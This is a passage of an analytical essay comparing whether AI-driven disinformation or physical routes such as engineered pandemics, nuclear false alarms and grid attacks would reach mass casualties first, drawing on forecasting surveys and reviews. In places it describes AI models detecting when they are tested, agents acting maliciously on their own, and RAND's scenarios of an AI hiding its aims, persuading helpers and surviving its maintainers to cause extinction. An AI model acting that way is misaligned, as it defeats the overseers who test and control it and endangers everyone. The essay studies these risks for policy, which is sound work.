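The Forecasting Research Institute asked a narrower question in a 2025 study. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. Both groups estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic, whether deliberate or accidental, that would kill more than 100,000 people.

The median expert put this chance at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about laboratory problems. Most of the forecasters didn't expect AI to do this before 2030, but later tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025. The experts also thought stricter safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

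This forecast depends on whether a good test score means a model would help someone carry out a real attack. The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt this, since o3 was one of the models that didn't clearly help beginners.

To compare the forecast with the Delphi study, we need the same time horizon. If the annual chance stayed at 1.5%, the chance over five years would be:

1 − (1 − 0.015)^5 ≈ 7.3%

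An annual risk of 0.3% would come to about 1.5% over five years. These epidemic figures are well below the Delphi figure of 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, but they cover only epidemics, use a lower threshold for deaths and include epidemics unrelated to AI. The Delphi figure also covers hacking, other weapons and purely financial disasters, so both estimates could be reasonable. The epidemic study had no matching question about false information, so its results can't be used to rank the two routes.

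Much higher thresholds produce much lower probabilities. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, and the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. They also say their own results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which is fairly weak support because 2.1% and 21% would agree in that sense.

The choice of experts can matter almost as much as the threshold. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. Superforecasters have a better record on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a track record on extinction forecasts. The AI experts know more about AI, though people who expect it to be dangerous may be more likely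 to study its risks.

### A review that gives no ranking

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on risks from the most capable general-purpose AI. It groups these risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, but does not rank them by severity. More than 100 experts contributed to or advised on the report, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

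Bengio and colleagues' judgements on the two routes are hard to compare because they rest on different kinds of evidence. For manipulation, they report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing in experiments, and later contests against champion debaters suggest that this now understates how persuasive the best models are. The connection between this measured effect and mass harm is uncertain. For biological weapons, they point to companies that added safeguards in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help for beginners. Such help is only a possibility, but its connection to mass harm is much clearer.

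They also warn that testing has become less reliable, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Tests could therefore miss dangerous abilities before release, and experts who rely on those tests might underestimate the danger.

### What changes the order

The panels differ in what they counted, how far ahead they looked and who took part.

| Who took part | What they judged | Horizon | Result |
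|---|---|---|---|
| 272 specialists in AI risk | Chance of mass death, huge financial loss or severe damage to institutions | 5 years | Weapons and cyberattacks above false information |
| 1,302 leaders and experts in many fields | Likely impact of global risks | 2 and 10 years | Misinformation above biological, chemical and nuclear weapons |
| 2,778 AI researchers | How much concern each scenario deserves | 30 years | False information above engineered viruses and similar tools |
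| 46 biology and biosecurity experts, 22 superforecasters | Chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | Each year | No comparison with false information |
| More than 100 AI experts | The evidence on emerging AI risks | Present evidence, with an outlook to 2030 | No ranking |

None of these panels compared the chances that each route would kill a million people. The Delphi study comes closest, and its higher figure for weapons is consistent with weapons causing deaths more directly. The surveys that ranked false information first are better evidence that people expect it to do widespread harm.

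Someone could accept all these estimates and still rank the information route higher because they care about more than deaths. Suppose they consider permanent worldwide dictatorship as bad as 100 million deaths. A 1% chance that false information leads to such a dictatorship would then be as bad, on average, as the certain loss of a million lives. More accurate forecasts of deaths wouldn't change their ranking much, because it depends mainly on how much they value freedom and how likely they think its permanent loss is.

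## Which route would reach mass harm first?

An information attack can start sooner than most physical ones because the tools are cheap and anyone can use them today. But nobody has shown that false information would kill a million people sooner than a physical attack would. Nuclear war is the fastest known way to kill that many. A false warning might start one, but the deaths would result from the nuclear weapons. A pandemic would probably take months to kill a million people.

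### The argument that information is faster

The argument has four premises:

1. AI tools that make convincing falsehoods already exist.
2. Using them takes no laboratory, explosives or robots.
3. Messages can reach millions of people within hours.
4. Harm on a very large scale follows.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2023) argued much of this case in his talk *AI And The Future Of Humanity*. He said science fiction usually assumes that a machine must become conscious and learn to move around the physical world before it can threaten humanity. He thought AI was far from doing either but didn't need to, because a system that masters language can manipulate people. "It can get humans to pull the trigger if it really needs to," he said. His most immediate example was the 2024 American presidential election, for which AI might mass-produce manifestos, fake news and even scriptures for new cults.

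Harari was mostly describing damage to trust and democracy. He compared AI to nuclear weapons, but he expected it to annihilate "our mental and social world". In a later interview he called it a "social weapon of mass destruction", according to GZERO Media's *AI is a “social weapon of mass destruction” to humanity*.

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that AI could do great harm long before it became superintelligent, because the damage a system can do depends more on its access to the world than on its intelligence. He suggested that terrorists with language models, perhaps helped by mass-produced propaganda, might bring about a nuclear war or release a pathogen worse than Covid. Both scenarios start partly with information, but nuclear weapons or pathogens cause the deaths.

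Marcus didn't claim that this would happen soon, or before anything else. When asked how likely it was, he said "We have no earthly idea", and he described present and future dangers as "not an either/or situation". A few months later he said he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios weren't concrete enough (CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023)). The two statements are compatible, since a pandemic worse than Covid could kill tens of millions of people without threatening the species.

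### How well the premises hold up

Harari was right that the tools were arriving. Three years after his talk, AI models were out-arguing debate champions. But the same models, or similar ones, can now also complete long cyberattacks on simulated networks, so both the information route and hacking have working tools. The pathogen route may still lack them, because it is unclear how much AI helps anyone make a pathogen.

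Falsehoods also generally require no materials, but they do need an audience, and the China-linked accounts of 2026 mostly failed to find one.

False stories can spread quickly online. In 2018, Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that true stories on Twitter took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both kinds about equally, so the difference came from human users. But people who see a false story aren't necessarily harmed by it, and the persuasive effect of a conversation mostly disappears within months.

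The argument therefore depends on whether enormous harm really follows, and here the evidence is weakest. Suppose 10 million people see a false claim about a cure. If 10% believe it, 1% of the believers act on it, and 1% of those die, the toll is:

10,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 100 deaths

At those invented rates, killing a million people would take 100 billion viewers, about twelve times the world's population. More dangerous claims would raise the rates, but each viewer can usually harm only a few people. To do more harm, a falsehood has to reach someone who commands an army or spread alongside something that kills people anyway, such as a disease.

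The known cases fit this pattern, since the Rwandan station RTLM had militias and a government behind it and the Southport rumour had neither. Harari's example has also turned out less dramatic than he feared. Bales judged in early 2025 that disinformation campaigns had plausibly not affected election results much so far, though he thought this could change.

### Six cases on four clocks

The table compares six cases by the four clocks. "Observed" means seen in a real case or a test, "estimated" means based on a calculation or an informed judgement, and "conjectured" means plausible but with little evidence.

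| Case | Until the capability exists | Preparation | From release to harm | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | Exists now (observed) | Hours to days (estimated) | One or two days for a weak bank to fail (observed) | Hours (observed) |
| Riot | Exists now (observed) | Minutes to hours (observed) | A day until the first riot, a week for others to follow (observed) | About a day (observed) |
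| False nuclear warning | Forged videos exist (observed); AI that fools warning sensors may be years away (conjectured) | Days to years (conjectured) | Millions of deaths within hours (estimated) | Six to ten minutes for a president (estimated) |
| Pandemic | May exist for trained people, later for beginners (conjectured) | Months to years (estimated) | About nine months to a million deaths, as with Covid (observed) | Weeks to contain it (estimated) |
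| Grid attack | Works in simulations (observed); a national attack may be years away (conjectured) | Six months or more, as in Ukraine in 2015 (observed) | Minutes to a blackout (observed); months without power to a million deaths (conjectured) | Days before deaths rise steeply (estimated) |
| Slow erosion of trust | Exists now (observed) | None, since nobody has to plan it (conjectured) | Decades of falling trust (observed); mass deaths at no known date (conjectured) | Years or decades (conjectured) |

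Information-based routes are fastest on the first two clocks. Someone can invent a rumour this afternoon, and a riot may start tomorrow. But the fourth column measures different harms in different rows. The bank run ends with a closed bank and the riot with burned buildings, whereas the nuclear and pandemic rows end with at least a million deaths. Comparing a rumour that takes a day with a pandemic that takes nine months therefore means comparing a small harm with an enormous one.

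A pandemic could also spread much faster than Covid did in 2020. *Malicious Use*, part of an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), points out that the Omicron variant had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe 100 days after scientists detected it. If a virus that spread as quickly killed 1% of the people it infected, more than four million people would die in those two places. But people would probably take more precautions against a deadlier virus. Omicron also descended from a virus that had had two years to adapt to humans, and an attacker might not have anything so infectious to start from.

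Most of the conjecture in the table is about when AI will make the physical attacks possible and whether false information will ever cause a million deaths by any path. We know fairly well how quickly rumours and viruses spread and how quickly banks fail, because the world has seen all of these happen.

### Starting sooner, killing fewer

A route can be the first to start, and even the likelier one to cause a catastrophe, while killing fewer people on average. The average depends on three numbers:

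expected deaths a year = attempts a year × chance that an attempt becomes a catastrophe × deaths if it does

The figures in this example are invented. Attackers start trying to cause a disaster with false messages now and with pathogens five years from now.

| | False messages | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance that an attempt becomes a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
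| Deaths in a catastrophe | 1 million | 10 million |
| Expected deaths a year, once attempts start | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths over the next 20 years | 20,000 | 150,000 |

Over those 20 years, there is about a 2% chance of a catastrophe from false messages and a 1.5% chance of one from a pathogen. The risk from false messages also begins five years earlier, but the expected toll from pathogens is more than seven times as high.

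The order depends heavily on the middle number, which is also the hardest to know. If we change only the chance that a false message becomes a catastrophe, we get:

| Chance per attempt | Expected deaths over 20 years | Compared with 150,000 from pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 2,000 | Far fewer |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20,000 | Fewer |
| About 1 in 133,000 | 150,000 | The same |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200,000 | More |
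| 1 in 10,000 | 2 million | Far more |

The order flips if the chance for each message reaches about 1 in 133,000. It also flips if we keep the original chance for each message and lower the chance for each pathogen attempt below 1 in 7,500. Nobody can measure either chance precisely enough to say which route would reach mass harm first.

History provides a little evidence. By a standard rule of thumb, if something has never happened in N independent attempts, its highest plausible chance per attempt is about 3 divided by N. Ruling out a chance of 1 in 133,000 would take roughly 400,000 failed attempts. There have certainly been more false posts than that, but most were not serious attempts to cause a disaster, and people wrote nearly all of them without today's AI.

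An average over all attempts may also hide the few that carry most of the risk. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 yearly attempts take place on quiet days, with a 1 in 10 million chance each, and ten during a military crisis, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each. The total risk is nearly the same as before, but the ten crisis attempts account for about 91% of it. A yearly count of forgeries would be a very poor measure of that danger.

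### RAND's attempt to find a way to kill everyone

Physical routes could cause many more than the ten million deaths in the pathogen column. In 2025, a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer published an analysis of whether AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would try. Vermeer described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. The team started from the hypothesis that no scenario exists in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it using three methods.

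The team thought some people would survive a nuclear war even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Humans live in too many places to target them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

**Pathogens** were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill more. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which the AI would have to find and kill separately. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the RAND team couldn't tell whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk but said it "cannot rule out the possibility".

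**Heating the planet** came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But factories can make far more powerful greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic output, could leave nowhere habitable. RAND's team called this a true extinction threat, though it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

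The heating scenario would also be hard to hide. In 2018, scientists reported that somebody was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. The extinction scenario needs at least 15,000 times that amount. Even if an AI stored the gas to release it all at once, factories on that scale would leak, and people would notice the construction, purchases and electricity use.

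Vermeer's team concluded that to carry out any of these plans, an AI would need to have extinction as its goal, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it is doing, and keep running after its human maintainers are dead. The third requirement is an information ability, so even the most physical scenarios in the study rely partly on information. No AI seems to meet all four requirements today. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that current systems can't make humanity lose control, but adds that some recent AI agents have acted maliciously on their own.

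Extinction requires far more deaths than catastrophe does. A disease that left 800,000 survivors would not cause extinction, even though it would kill more than eight billion people. Killing just one person in 8,000 would cause about a million deaths. RAND's finding that extinction is hard to cause is good news, but it gives almost no reassurance about the harms most of the debate is about.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on these dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI could take over without killing everyone. It gave the example of the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to kill everyone else. The organisation added that false stories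 could weaken people's will to resist.

This is a fair criticism of using extinction as the only test. But the Dutch surrendered because a German army had already invaded and was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. An AI would need an equally believable threat, and killing a few thousand people wouldn't create one unless the AI had the forces to kill more. The example therefore supports the mixed route rather than persuasion alone.

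The methods could also work together. The RAND team noted that a pathogen would not need to be as deadly if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving cities, and that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. But each extra method needs its own equipment and planning, and gives people another chance to notice.

### How each route can make the other worse

False information can turn a containable outbreak into an uncontained one if it changes the behaviour of even a modest number of people. Suppose each infected person normally infects two others, but only 0.8 if everyone follows the health rules. If a share f of people ignore them, the average is roughly:

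0.8 × (1 − f) + 2 × f

This passes 1, the point at which an outbreak starts growing, when f is one in six. Over ten rounds of infection, 1,000 new cases per round would fall to about 430 if 10% of people ignored the rules, but rise to about 2,600 if 25% did. These figures are very rough because real people mix unevenly, but they show why a rumour that persuades only 15% of the population could matter a great deal in one outbreak and hardly at all in another. A much less infectious disease would die out despite the rumour, and a much more infectious one would spread even if everyone obeyed the rules.

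Physical disasters also make people readier to believe rumours. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman suggested that the strength of a rumour depends on two things multiplied together:

rumour strength ≈ importance of the subject × ambiguity of the facts

A disaster increases both. People urgently need to know whether the water is safe, at a time when the telephones have stopped working and officials know very little. The formula is only a rule of thumb, and later research has put more weight on anxiety.

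The worst example probably followed the earthquake that struck Tokyo and Yokohama on 1 September 1923 and killed about 105,000 people. Rumours spread within hours that Koreans were poisoning wells and setting fires. Some officials passed the rumours on as fact, and the earthquake had destroyed the offices of most of the Tokyo newspapers that might have corrected them. Vigilantes, police and soldiers then murdered Koreans for days. Estimates of the number killed range from a few hundred, in official counts, to more than 6,000. As in Rwanda, hostility and armed men were already there, and the earthquake added fear.

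An attacker who understood this might cut the power first and spread the rumours afterwards. The blackout would make people anxious and stop many of them from checking what they heard. But it would also hinder the attacker, because phones run out of battery and fake accounts can't reach people who are offline. So a partial blackout, or one in the next city, might suit this plan better than a complete one.

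In a loop like the one in Bales's polycrisis, each harm feeds the next. He considers such loops most worrying when the effect shrinks slowly, or not at all, from one round to the next. If each round adds half as much harm as the one before, the total ends up at twice the original harm:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2

If each round adds 90% as much as the one before, the total is ten times the original. At 100% or more, the total grows until something outside the loop stops it. Nobody has measured this percentage for any real society, so the loop is a reason for concern but can't yet support a forecast.

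### Is disinformation mainly a risk factor?

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, calls AI-boosted disinformation "a risk factor for catastrophes, because it undermines societies' ability to address catastrophes". A risk factor makes some other harm more likely or more severe, as an icy road does with car crashes. Disinformation can therefore be worth reducing even if it injures few people on its own.

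This seems right for pandemics. A dangerous virus would kill people even without false claims about it, though probably fewer, whereas the false claims would do limited damage if the virus weren't dangerous. It also fits the slow loss of shared facts, since in every detailed scenario something else has to cause the deaths.

The description fits a false nuclear warning less well. The missiles exist in peacetime and usually stay where they are. If a forged message led a president to launch them, we would call the message the cause of the war, or at least its trigger. RAND's team treated deception as one of three ways that AI might lead to nuclear use. It divided deception into propaganda that changes how leaders see an enemy and manipulated technical data that makes them believe an attack is under way. According to a November 2025 RAND newsletter, a separate article by RAND researchers described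 six ways AI could start a major war and argued that it probably won't.

The risk-factor view is also incomplete if we count the loss of freedom as well as deaths. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a few governments or companies could use persuasive AI and surveillance to control what people believe, perhaps permanently. They wouldn't need a virus or missile, although a government would still need police and soldiers to deal with anyone who wasn't persuaded.

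A risk factor can contribute to more deaths than it causes directly. In the invented example, pathogens caused 10,000 expected deaths a year, and false information caused 1,000 through catastrophes of its own. If a fifth of the pathogen deaths would not have happened without false information, it contributed to another 2,000. Those deaths would be listed under pathogens, so counting only the 1,000 direct deaths would miss two-thirds of the harm from false information.

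### How to divide effort between defences

Money should go where the next pound prevents the most harm, which may not be the biggest risk. Suppose, still with the invented figures, that spending £10 million on checking DNA orders would reduce pathogen deaths by 10%, saving 1,000 lives a year on average. Spending the same amount on countering falsehoods might reduce their total damage by 10%, saving 300. DNA checks would then be the better use of the money. But if a campaign against falsehoods could achieve the same 10% reduction for £2 million, it would save more lives per pound than the DNA checks.

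Marcus is suspicious of all rankings. He points out that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but nobody thinks doctors should stop working on sepsis. He is right that coming second is no reason to ignore a danger, but a health service still needs some idea of what each sepsis specialist would achieve to decide how many to train.

Some defences protect people whatever they believe. Cleaner indoor air lowers the risk even for someone who thinks an outbreak is a hoax, and a company can refuse to sell dangerous DNA without persuading the public of anything. Vaccines and lockdowns depend much more on trust. So the more we expect false information to spread during a pandemic, the stronger the case for physical defences such as air filters and DNA checks.

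Money spent on keeping information accurate would probably do the most good in the few places where one false belief could have deadly results, such as military hotlines, missile warning centres and emergency alert systems. Trying to reduce falsehoods across the whole internet would cost far more and mostly affect harmless stories, and it could make people distrust accurate news too.

The time left to respond also affects which defences can work. A president with six minutes to respond has no time to wait for a fact-check, so a second, independent sensor has to be in place beforehand. Deposit insurance also has to be in place early, so that savers already have a reason to ignore a rumour when they hear it. An outbreak leaves more time, but only if somebody notices it early. That is one reason why Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, along with fewer nuclear weapons and tighter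 limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases. Governments can take these measures without settling whether an AI, a terrorist or an accident is the likelier cause.
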